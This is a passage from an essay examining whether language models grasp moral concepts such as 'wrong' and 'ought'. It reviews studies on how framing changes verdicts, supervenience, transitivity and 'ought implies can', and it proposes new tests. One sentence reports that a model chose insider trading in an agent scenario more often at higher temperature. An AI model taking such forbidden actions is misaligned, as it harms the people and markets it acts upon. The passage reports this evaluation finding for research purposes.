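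The studies also measure change differently. A model that takes an action 95 percent of the time in one wording and 55 percent in another has moved 40 points, but its most frequent answer is the same, and Madur compared only the majority of three answers. The 99-point gap is the largest among 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva report averages. Their study also allowed five verdicts, and 42 percent of the flips caused by their changes to the posts did not affect whether the narrator was blamed, such as a move from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is". Results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate of insider trading from 5.3 to 53.3 percent.

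But the most important factor may be how balanced the dilemma is. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts blaming no one flipped 54 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts blaming the other party. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed no one. After his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, though he had done the same thing.

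Huang's model of framing describes this pattern. Let θ be how far a model leans toward an option, from −1 to 1, as measured by graded ratings. Let m be how strongly the form of the question pushes it, and s how gradually its choices change with its leaning. The chances of choosing the option under a favorable and an unfavorable form are

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

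With a modest push of m = 0.1, a decisive model (s = 0.05) whose leaning is 0.8 chooses the option practically every time under both forms. If its leaning is 0, it chooses the option 88 percent of the time under one form and 12 percent under the other. A more hesitant model (s = 0.5) with the same push and a leaning of 0 would move only from 55 to 45 percent. So even a small push from the wording can cause a very large swing if the model is decisive and near a tie. Huang fitted this formula to changes in the question, not to rewritten stories, so we can't assume that it explains the 99-point gap. But that gap did occur in scenarios designed to be balanced.

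### Does an unstable verdict show that the concept is missing?

The argument is that someone who grasps a moral concept applies it to the case, so if a model gives different verdicts on two wordings of the same case, at least one of them did not come from applying the concept.

A person whose verdict changes with the wording can still have the moral concept. Even a full grasp of "wrong" might not settle a balanced dilemma, so something else has to, such as the order of the closing speeches for a tired juror. People also choose differently between the same two medical programs when the outcomes are described as lives saved instead of lives lost, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand death. If those who grasp a concept often give unstable verdicts on balanced dilemmas, then instability on those dilemmas is at most weak evidence that someone lacks the concept.

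As with borderline cases, someone who understands that a case is balanced should hesitate. A model that acts in half the runs under every wording has a stability of 1 and a decisiveness of 0, which may reflect the case fairly. A model that acts in 90 percent of runs under three wordings and 10 percent under two others nearly always makes the same choice under a given wording, but that choice changes with the wording. This is more worrying because its choices under each wording give no sign that the case is close. Even so, this pattern is stronger evidence that the model handles close cases badly than that it has no idea what makes an act wrong.

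Unstable verdicts on clear cases would be far more damaging. If a model condemned beating a dog for fun in one wording and excused it in another, we could hardly say that the concept left the matter open. The evidence so far suggests this is uncommon. Huang found that the bias vanished on dilemmas where a model's graded ratings leaned strongly one way. On 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, all five models gave the same verdict in instant mode, and Madur notes that the other 21 were mostly cases that moral philosophers treat as contested. So the models seem to be unsettled on roughly the same cases as thoughtful people. A more useful experiment would reword a large number of cases that no competent judge would find difficult, which none of these studies set out to do.

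Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of their results. The model may have a hidden policy, a settled way of going from situations to choices, that its wording-sensitive behavior reflects with some noise. Or it may have no such policy, and the dependence on wording is simply how a text predictor works. On the first explanation, a model could possess a moral concept but apply it unreliably because wording interferes. On the second, its verdicts in these cases would not express any one concept. Huang found agreement between graded ratings, free answers and balanced yes-or-no questions, which is some evidence for the first explanation, because a model with no underlying leaning would be unlikely to give matching answers across such different formats. But Huang never changed the stories, so the model might have a policy for one telling of a story that doesn't hold across several.

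A model can also be stable without grasping the concept. If it gives the same answer to everything, it has perfect stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. Only its Pareto viability score of 0 reveals the problem, because a constant answer is right in exactly half of the settled versions. Even a perfect overall score may require little understanding. Llama 3.3 got its 1.00 on the chemical leak, where several models did whatever the engineer asked at every level of stakes and handled the settled versions correctly. A model could do both by following a rule with no moral content, such as "Do what the engineer asks unless someone in charge says it's unnecessary."

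Training can also make verdicts more stable. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 14.3 to 6.6 percent when the order of the options was switched, but did not make the model noticeably less likely to side with the narrator.

A model that was only skilled at using moral vocabulary would probably pass most paraphrase tests too, since text prediction rewards treating "took without asking" and "helped himself to" alike. A steady verdict is better evidence if the model also changes it for a good reason. For example, a model might condemn a brother for reading his sister's diary in all five wordings of a story, then excuse him in all five when the story adds that she asked him to read it. A model that always gave the same answer could not produce this result, and sensitivity to a particular phrase would not easily explain it.

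## Do only the morally relevant facts change a model's verdict?

Besides rewording a case, a tester can change its facts and see whether the verdict changes for a good reason. People disagree about which facts count as good reasons, and that is itself a moral question. But nearly everyone accepts supervenience, the minimum requirement that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some base fact (a non-moral fact on which a case's moral status depends).

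The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it were exactly like this one in every other way, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences.

### Within one world and across worlds

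Let F be a moral property such as wrongness, and let G be a base property, which may be as complicated as a full description of the embezzlement. The within-world form of the principle, usually called weak supervenience, is

□ ∀x [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ ∀y (Gy → Fy))].

In words, anything that is wrong must have some base property such that everything else with that property is wrong too. The across-world form, strong supervenience, adds a second "necessarily":

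□ ∀x [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ □ ∀y (Gy → Fy))].

If utilitarianism were true in one possible world and Kant's ethics in another, the weak form would still hold, because exact duplicates within each world would always have the same moral status. But a lie that makes people happier could be right in the first world while its exact duplicate was wrong in the second. The strong form rules out such differences between worlds.

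Both forms are about acts and their properties, whereas in a test we observe judgments. James Klagge therefore stated a version about judges, on which it is a mistake to treat two cases as morally different while believing them alike in all base facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible mistakes: one of the judgments might be false or unjustified, judging that way might be unethical, or the judge might be misusing moral words. Only the last would count directly against having the concept.

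### Is the denial a misuse of words?

In a 1952 passage quoted in *A Modal Logic of Supervenience* (Fan, 2016), R. M. Hare imagines someone who calls St. Francis a good man, but adds that another man might have been in exactly the same circumstances and behaved in exactly the same way without being good. Hare calls this combination "logically impossible". A listener would at first be puzzled, and might then suspect that the speaker didn't know what "good" means. According to *Why believe in normative supervenience?* (Roberts, 2018), many metaethicists hold that people who fail to respect supervenience show themselves to be incompetent with moral terms.

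If that view is right, supervenience is close to an ideal test question, because the answer would depend only on the concept, not on anyone's moral opinions. But some philosophers who plainly understand "good" doubt the principle. Nicholas Sturgeon accepts that moral facts cannot vary unless natural facts do, but only because he thinks moral facts *are* natural facts. He argues that someone who rejects that theory can reject the principle too. Replacing "natural" with "non-moral" doesn't solve the problem. If goodness is pleasantness, two situations might differ only in how much pleasantness they contain, which would be a moral difference without a non-moral one. Sturgeon concludes that no interesting version of the principle is neutral between moral theories. If he is right, it is hard to see how merely understanding "wrong" could commit everyone to an interesting version of it.

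Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can coherently suppose either that utilitarianism is true or that Kant was right, without changing any base fact. What we can conceive is usually a good guide to what is possible, so there may be two worlds alike in every base fact where different moral principles hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its being any of several numbers, but does not think that plutonium atoms could really differ in atomic number. This reply seems good to anyone who already thinks that basic moral truths are fixed in the way atomic numbers are, which is roughly what Hattiangadi denies.

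These disputes affect how a tester should build the question more than whether to ask it. Hattiangadi's argument compares different worlds, so it does not refute the within-world form. Roberts accepts that the same reasons require the same judgment, but doubts that the reasons can always be stated in base terms. An act may be wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person, but "gratuitous" and "innocent" are also moral words. So a tester should place both acts in one world and describe them identically, moral words included. It would be very hard to credit a speaker with the concept if they still called one act wrong and the other right, and saw no need for any difference between them.

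### Agreeing, matching and explaining

A test could measure whether a model agrees with the principle, whether it gives the same verdict on two cases with all the same base facts, or whether it can name a base fact that differs when its verdicts differ.

A model's agreement with the principle is weak evidence, because philosophy textbooks state it and the model could repeat it by rote. Matching verdicts on identical descriptions are also weak evidence, since a pocket calculator gives the same answer whenever someone enters the same sum. A language model assigns the same probabilities to the same text, so if it judges an identical description differently, the usual cause is the random sampling of words, which mostly shows that the case was close.

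A model's explanations are more promising evidence. Suppose a tester tells a model that two bank managers in the same city committed embezzlements alike in every respect, and that a respected judge condemned the first but found the second acceptable. A model that grasps "wrong" should object, or ask what else was different. A model that is only skilled at using moral vocabulary might say that context matters and praise the judge's nuance. The tester would also need a control, such as two identical babies whose parents named one Rosa and the other Clara. No difference between the babies has to explain their different names. A model that asks for a further difference in the embezzlement case, but not in the naming case, treats "wrong" and the names as someone who understands them would. No published experiment on language models seems to have tried this.

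A tester can also ask a model to explain its mismatched verdicts. Models produce explanations easily, so the fact given in the explanation has to be in the stories, and changing that fact alone should change the verdict.

### Sad stories and hit-and-run victims

A judge who condemned lies told on Tuesdays and excused the same lies on Wednesdays would not violate supervenience, since the day of the week is a base fact. Our complaint would be that the day is irrelevant. Let b be all the base facts of a case, r(b) the morally relevant ones and V the verdict. Then

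supervenience requires: if b = b′, then V = V′,

relevance requires: if r(b) = r(b′), then V = V′.

Cases with the same base facts also have the same relevant facts, but cases with the same relevant facts can differ in other base facts. Requiring the same verdict whenever the relevant facts match therefore covers more pairs of cases and demands more of the judge than requiring it only when all the base facts match. The tester must also take a moral position on which facts matter.

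Most experiments that add irrelevant material test whether only morally relevant facts change a model's verdict. Shaw and colleagues did this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short narratives and 30 images, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One narrative might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse a person from ordinary duties, and placed the rest before moral questions. In 687 of these questions, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them.

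On these clear cases, unpleasant narratives lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to the better action by an average of 29.7 percentage points. At least two-thirds of this drop must have come from putting any story before the question, rather than from the story's emotional effect, because unpleasant narratives lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model compared with neutral ones.

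Emotion had a much larger effect in another part of the study, where models judged other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations. Unpleasant narratives raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no narrative and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

Three of the four models that read the narratives were very small, and the effects were consistently weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. The figures are also changes in probability, so a model that drops from 95 to 65 percent on helping the victim still favors helping. But telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it, and letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made no substantial difference.

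Qwen's reasoning suggests that its answer may have shifted because it was predicting what the user would do rather than judging what the user ought to do. After a narrative about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, it considered that the user might be in a bad mood and how that would affect their choice. If models regularly confused these two questions, that would be real evidence against their grasp of "ought". However, the test only asked the model to choose between two actions, so Qwen may have misread the task. Misreading doesn't explain Gemma's shift, because "It's wrong" is clearly a moral verdict.

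Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments on people, in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passersby less helpful. They also concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. The untidy roommate is a good example, since some people would say you owe less help to a roommate who never cleans.

### Changing only who is involved

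Swapping one name for another comes closer to a test of supervenience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that moral properties depend only on properties that more than one person can have, such as being a nurse or being in pain, and not on being a particular person. If it was wrong of Anna to read the diary, it would have been wrong of anyone exactly like Anna in exactly her position. But a name can suggest someone's sex, age or origin, so the tester should use names that suggest the same things.

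There is little evidence on the effect of names. In Libert and colleagues' agent scenarios, renaming the manager had much less effect than rewording the story.

Changing someone's ethnicity or religion is different because it changes a base fact. A bigot who excuses cruelty to one group satisfies supervenience, and probably has the concept of wrongness but applies it unjustly. So a model's bias against a group is a serious fault but only weak evidence that the model lacks moral concepts. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the model says that ethnicity makes no difference but its verdicts vary with ethnicity, since they then depend on something the model doesn't count as a reason.

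Translation raises a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that models rated ambiguous stories about officials exploiting the public, or about betrayal within an organization, markedly more harshly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. The language of a story doesn't change what the people in it did, but when the story leaves details open, the language may suggest a country, and with it facts about how officials there usually behave.

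### Can a model put wrongs in order?

Another formal constraint is that comparisons must be transitive. If hitting a stranger is worse than insulting a friend, and insulting a friend is worse than skipping a ceremony, then hitting the stranger is worse than skipping the ceremony. No scale of wrongness can represent choices that are not transitive. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices are transitive.

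The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They presented two violations at a time to each of five models, which chose the worse one. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gives 60 sets of choices in all. With reasoning turned off, the researchers read the probability of each choice, P(x over y), directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers.

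They then applied three standards:

- A single ranking fits if the model favors the higher-ranked violation in every pair with probability at least 0.5. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- The ranking is decisive if that probability is at least 0.9 in every pair. This held in 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- The model might instead switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. Its probabilities must then satisfy P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1, along with further conditions. For example, a model that picks x over y and y over z 90 percent of the time must pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time. Only 13 sets met this standard.

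Wasson and colleagues regard these results as discouraging, but 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, so something was giving the choices an order. A model choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a transitive pattern only about 1 time in 416 (7! of the 2²¹ possible patterns).

The models may not have been ranking the violations by wrongness. Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or the way in which transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok, xAI's model, gave almost the opposite ranking, and physical care fell from first place to second-last. If the test listed the seven principles in a consistent order, a model that always picked the first violation would produce a perfect ranking, and the opposite ranking when the order was reversed. Passing the transitivity test is therefore little evidence that a model is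 judging wrongness unless its ranking stays the same when the order is reversed. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but its result stayed the same in only three of its six comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artifact of averaging, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Their concern is fair, but averaging over both orders of the options also cancels any preference for the first or second option, so it may reveal a leaning that this preference had hidden. The averaged rankings are also consistent with the judgments of human raters, who rated physical-care violations as more severe than loyalty violations at every level. Averaging over the two orders but keeping the six levels of severity separate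 would help show whether the ranking is an artifact.

Failure is also hard to interpret. A person may understand "wrong" well and have no idea whether defiling a temple is worse than betraying a friend. That indecision rules out a decisive ranking, and if forced to choose, the person might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The test would provide better evidence about possession if it used violations that competent judges can easily rank.

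### Would it still be wrong if the rules allowed it?

Ana's question about the beaten servant tested whether "wrong" meant more to her than "against the rules". Psychologists have a standard version of this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in it to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators. They described children's misdeeds to children and asked, among other things, whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting or pulling hair is not.

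The task seems to detect an understanding that some acts are wrong whatever anyone in charge says. Researchers therefore tried it on psychopathic offenders, who, like the unmoved speaker in Michael Smith's comparison with the blind, can talk about morality but seem not to care about it. James Blair (1995) found that these offenders did not distinguish such acts from mere breaches of rules as others do. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that *no* transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of rules. Some took this as a sign that people without empathy cannot see suffering as a reason that holds independently of authority.

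The sample was small, and prisoners have an obvious motive to condemn everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed the benefit of doing so by telling a larger group of offenders that exactly half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asking them to identify those acts. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders answered, although scores on some components of psychopathy did. On this evidence, the earlier result may have reflected a wish to make a good impression more than a missing concept.

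This history is useful for testing language models, because chatbot training also rewards making a good impression. A cautious model might answer "still wrong" to everything. What matters is the difference

D = P(still wrong | moral act) − P(still wrong | conventional act),

where both probabilities are for cases in which the relevant authority has given permission. A model that condemns everything scores 0, and so does one that defers to every authority. The forced choice that Aharoni and colleagues used would work for models too.

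Direct tests of this kind on language models seem to be lacking. The closest work, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), studies the internal components that influence a model's moral answers. It uses control questions based on Turiel's contrast to test, in 14 models, whether these components respond to moral content in particular or to norms of any kind. Most earlier studies it cites could not distinguish a response to moral content from a response to norms in general, because they compared moral text only with immoral or neutral text.

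A behavioral test could use invented societies, since a model has surely read that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it. Suppose a village council forbids red scarves at its meetings. In one story the rule is only a custom, and in another the sight of red gives one villager seizures. The council then lifts the rule, and a man who knows all this wears a red scarf to the next meeting. Someone who grasps "wrong" should no longer object in the first story but should still object in the second. A third story could mention a villager whose seizures have nothing to do with colors, to catch a model that reacts only to the word "seizure".

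Harm alone should not decide a model's verdict, either. Driving on the left is dangerous and wrong where everyone drives on the right, but it would be fine if the rule and everyone's habits changed together. A model that understood why the act was wrong would take into account that permitting an act sometimes also removes its harm.

The same design can test whether a model uses "wrong" to mean only "disapproved of". The tester adds that everyone in the village except the man who has the seizures approves of the red scarf. A model that uses "wrong" to mean "disapproved of by the people there" should then withdraw its objection. But a model that keeps its objection could still be using "wrong" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to report the disapproval of the people who wrote its training text, most of whom would side with the man.

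## Do models hold that people are obliged to do only what they can?

When a child is drowning, a good swimmer on the bank seems obliged to help, but a prisoner watching from a locked cell does not. The principle that "ought implies can" generalizes this to say that people are obliged to do only what they can. If the principle were part of what "ought" means, a model that rejected it would probably misunderstand the word. But philosophers disagree about what sort of truth the principle is, and researchers who have asked ordinary people about it disagree about whether those people accept it.

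### Four meanings of "can"

van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten versions of the principle, which differ mainly in what they mean by "can". They write ⊗ᵢφ for "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ", ◇φ for "φ can still become true" and [i]φ for "i sees to it that φ". Four of the versions show the range:

- Logical possibility: ⊗ᵢφ → ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ. A person's obligations must not contradict one another.
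- Actual possibility: ⊗ᵢφ → ◇φ. What is obligatory must still be able to come about, by whatever means.
- Ability: ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ. The person must have a choice that would guarantee it.
- Control: ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ). The person must also have a choice that would guarantee the opposite.

Suppose Lena has promised that a sickroom window will be open at noon. If someone has welded it shut, she is already released from her obligation under the actual-possibility version. If burglars have tied her to a chair but a nurse might come in and open the window, it can still be open at noon, so she is released only under the ability and control versions. If she is free but the nurse can open the window from outside whatever Lena does, Lena can make sure it is open but not that it stays shut. She is then released only under the control version, which suggests that this version requires too much. If she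 has also promised someone else to keep the window shut, the logical-possibility version implies that she cannot be obliged to keep both promises.

### A truth about words, a moral principle or a hint?

In *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, van Inwagen says that many philosophers, perhaps most, regard the principle as analytic, meaning true by virtue of its words alone. On this view, "She ought to, but she can't" is a contradiction, like "Pat is a bachelor, but not male".

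"Ought implies can" might instead be a moral principle, based on the idea that it is unfair to demand the impossible. Someone who denied it would then have a harsh moral outlook but could understand "ought" perfectly well. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the principle. In The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016), he grants that many people find it unfair to have duties they can't fulfill, but he thinks morality is like that.

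Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation. There is usually no point in telling people to do what they can't, so a listener assumes that they can. A speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction, for example by saying "You ought to pay him back, though I know you can't." R. M. Hare held that "ought" presupposes "can". Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, point out that philosophers have offered counterexamples to the claims that "ought" entails, presupposes and conversationally suggests "can".

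If the principle is true because of what its words mean, inability should cancel an obligation in every context. If it is only a conversational suggestion, inability should cancel some obligations but not others.

### What people say about impossible duties

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments with about 40 people per condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown at the airport, but a serious car accident that day leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty percent chose "obligated, but not able". In another story, Michael sees a girl drowning. Ninety-five percent said that he ought to save her but couldn't in each of two versions, one where his legs had been paralyzed since birth and one where no human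 could have swum fast enough. In the second version, Michael would have no duty even under the actual-possibility version of the principle.

People were much less willing to blame Walter than to call him obligated. Buckwalter and Turri asked one group about his obligation, and 85 percent said he was obligated but unable. They asked another group about blame, and 97 percent said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary people reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

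Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (*Does ought imply can?*, 2017) suspected that participants who chose "obligated, but not able" were only summarizing the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then has an accident. With the original options, 88 percent chose that answer. When the options read "obligated, *even if* not able" and "not obligated, *because* not able", only 5 percent chose the first. They also asked people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 of 31 said no.

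They then repeated four of the stories with clearer instructions and only two options. The table gives the share who ascribed the duty.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promised airport pickup, car accident | 80% | 1% |
| Playground worker with sudden paralysis, broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| Lifeguard, two swimmers too far apart | 93% | 21% |
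| Drowning girl, bystander with sudden paralysis | 88% | 27% |

The word "because" might have led people to choose the second option. But in the playground story, removing the clauses about inability from the options hardly changed the result. Some of those who still ascribed a duty had changed the story, for instance by saying that the lifeguard should at least *try* to reach both swimmers.

*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) compares being unable to keep a promise through no fault of one's own with being unable to keep it through one's own fault. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he doesn't feel like going and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to arrive on time. Participants rated whether it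 was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports that 68 percent denied this when the car had broken down, but 60 percent affirmed it when Adams had stayed at home.

The question named the time and included the word "still", so it is harder to dismiss the answers as summaries of the story. But *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Cohen 2017) describes a follow-up by Michael Hannon in which 70 percent of participants agreed that Adams still ought to go. When Hannon asked what they meant, 58 percent of those who agreed chose the statement that Adams ought to *have* met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most about three in ten participants thought Adams had a duty to do what had become impossible.

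A larger study does little to settle the matter. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues gave 1,070 people one of several versions of a story about a train passenger who doesn't give up a seat to someone with a broken leg. Even when the passenger was asleep, most people who were asked whether the passenger ought to give up the seat agreed. But people who were asked whether the sleeping passenger could give it up typically agreed too, though somewhat less firmly, and nobody answered both questions. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone ascribed a duty they thought impossible to fulfill.

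On balance, most people seem to think that a blameless inability cancels a duty, but they are divided about cases where someone deliberately made themselves unable to fulfil it. A minority may reject the principle altogether. So someone can understand "ought" and deny the principle without holding an unusual theory, like those of Williamson's experts. A model's rejection of the principle is therefore at most weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

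Suppose a quarter of judges who grasp "ought" would reject the principle, as would half of those who don't. A rejection would then lower the probability that a model grasps "ought" only from 0.3 to 0.18. Accepting the principle is also weak evidence of grasping "ought", as with supervenience, since a model could repeat it by rote.

A defender of the principle could reply that philosophers use a refined concept of obligation, while the people in these experiments use an ordinary one. Henne and colleagues object that philosophers usually claim to be describing the ordinary concept. Even if the defender is right, a model that rejected the principle could still have the concept most people have.

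### When the word "must" decides the answer

Another experiment tested whether models' judgments about obligation depend on the situation or on the wording of the sentence. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They did the same with sentences about people's roles, such as one about a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expresses a duty or permission. The table gives the share of sentences for which the models said yes.

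| Model | Everyday, plain | Everyday, with keyword | Role, plain | Role, with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

This pattern could count against a model's grasp of obligation more directly than rejecting "ought implies can" would. A person who thinks Walter still has to go to the airport has considered his promise and his accident, and holds a view that some moral philosophers defend. No moral theory holds that a parent gains a duty to add protein powder because somebody adds "ought to" to the sentence. A respondent who understands obligation should rarely make that mistake, while a system that had only learned which words accompany talk of duty would make it constantly.

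But Park and colleagues were asking whether a sentence is deontic, which is not quite the same as asking whether anyone has a duty. "I ought to put extra protein powder in her shake" is arguably a deontic sentence whether or not it is true, just as "The moon is made of cheese" is a sentence about the moon. A linguist might have given GPT-4o's answers. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone 8B answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the keywords. The other models still answered yes more often when a keyword was present.

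People were also sensitive to the keywords. One hundred participants rated how far sentences implied an obligation, and "must" raised their average for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's average rose much more, from 0.10 to 4.90, but the scales don't match exactly, since the participants' scale started at 1 and an average of 0.10 is possible only on a scale that starts lower.

The proposed remedy was to show each model four labeled sentences, two that express an obligation and two that don't, and to ask for reasoning. One of the negative examples was "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party." On average, models then called 28 percent of the everyday sentences with keywords deontic, down from 88 percent. GPT-4o's share fell from 62 percent (already lower than in the main experiment) to 8, and Qwen2's fell from 94 to 47. The average for the role sentences stayed at 95 percent.

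The four examples probably showed GPT-4o which question the researchers had in mind rather than teaching it what an obligation is, so much of its original bias was probably a misreading. The steady result for the role sentences is less reassuring than it looks, because the negative examples for that set contained no keywords, and a model could have kept using "must" as its cue and still scored well. Qwen2's remaining errors are harder to excuse, although it is a small and now old model.

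Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deontic Gap* that AI-generated text uses "should" and "have to" less than people's writing does. They attribute this to the formal prose in the training text. The difference is little evidence of how models judge duties.

### The only key to the hall

Park and colleagues also came close to testing "ought implies can". They wrote 110 scenarios in which a person has an obligation and something then gets in the way, and asked models whether the person still had to comply. Adding keywords changed the answers little and in no consistent direction, which suggests that keywords affect models' answers less when a story supplies a reason for or against the duty. But in the published example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank when a family emergency calls her out of town. She *could* still keep her promise, though her family would then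 have to manage without her. If a model answers that she doesn't have to keep it, that may be because the model treats her duty to her family as more important, which is compatible with rejecting "ought implies can".

A more direct test would change ability and as little else as possible. Suppose Ines has promised to open the village hall for a choir at six. She has the hall's only key, there is no other way in, and she cannot reach anyone who could help. At half past five, one of four things happens:

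- A thief steals her umbrella.
- A thief steals her key.
- She throws her umbrella into the river because she doesn't feel like going.
- She throws her key into the river because she doesn't feel like going.

At six the hall is still locked. The tester asks the model in some runs whether Ines was still obliged at six to open it, and in others whether she is to blame. A control question, whether she could have opened it at six, would identify a model that had misread the story. The umbrella stories use nearly the same words but leave her able to get in, so a competent judge should say that she was obliged and is to blame. A model that says she was not obliged because someone stole her umbrella is responding to the theft rather than to whether she could open the hall.

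The key stories could produce several patterns:

| Obliged, key stolen | Obliged, key thrown away | To blame, key stolen | To blame, key thrown away | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Accepts "ought implies can" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rejects it, but excuses blameless failure |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Lets duty depend on fault |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ignores ability |
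| No | No | No | No | Excuses any inability, even a deliberate one |

Thoughtful people defend the first two patterns, and the third matches the majority answers about Adams, so all three would be compatible with grasp and the tester should not single one out as correct. The fourth would be a bad sign if the model had also said that Ines could not get in, because almost nobody in Buckwalter and Turri's experiment blamed Walter for his accident. The fifth would suggest that the model has learned "she couldn't" as a standard excuse without seeing why it excuses.

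The tester should also ask whether Ines "ought to *have* kept the key", since many people seem to have meant something like this about Adams. Each story should have two versions, one that says she "must" open the hall and one that mentions only her promise. If the model judged her still obliged after the theft only in the version with "must", its verdict would depend on that keyword even though the story gives a good reason to ignore it.

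## Do models revise a verdict when, and only when, a new fact calls for it?

Maya promised to help her neighbor move house, but she doesn't turn up. She seems to have acted wrongly. Most of us would withdraw that verdict if we learned that she was driving an injured cyclist to the hospital, but not if we learned only that it was cloudy. Someone who understands why it is wrong to break a promise can usually tell which new facts would matter, so a tester can add facts one at a time and see which change a model's verdict.

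### How a new fact can change a verdict

In his work on knowledge, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between a reason and the conclusion it seemed to support. For example, a wall that looks red is probably red. If we learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance is no longer much evidence of its color, though the lamp doesn't show that the wall is some other color.

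Jonathan Dancy drew similar distinctions for moral reasons in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Some facts *disable* a reason, so that it no longer counts at all. Others intensify or attenuate it, so that it counts for more or less. Maya's case can illustrate all of these:

| Fact added | Effect on the promise | Was it wrong to stay away? | What does she owe Paul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was driving an injured cyclist to the hospital | Outweighs it | No | An explanation |
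| Paul got the promise by threatening her | Disables it | No | Nothing |
| Paul had five other helpers | Weakens it | Yes, but less so | An apology |
| Paul had no other helper and had to be out by dark | Strengthens it | Yes, more so | More than an apology |
| An ambulance took an injured cyclist to the hospital while she watched television | None | Yes | An apology |

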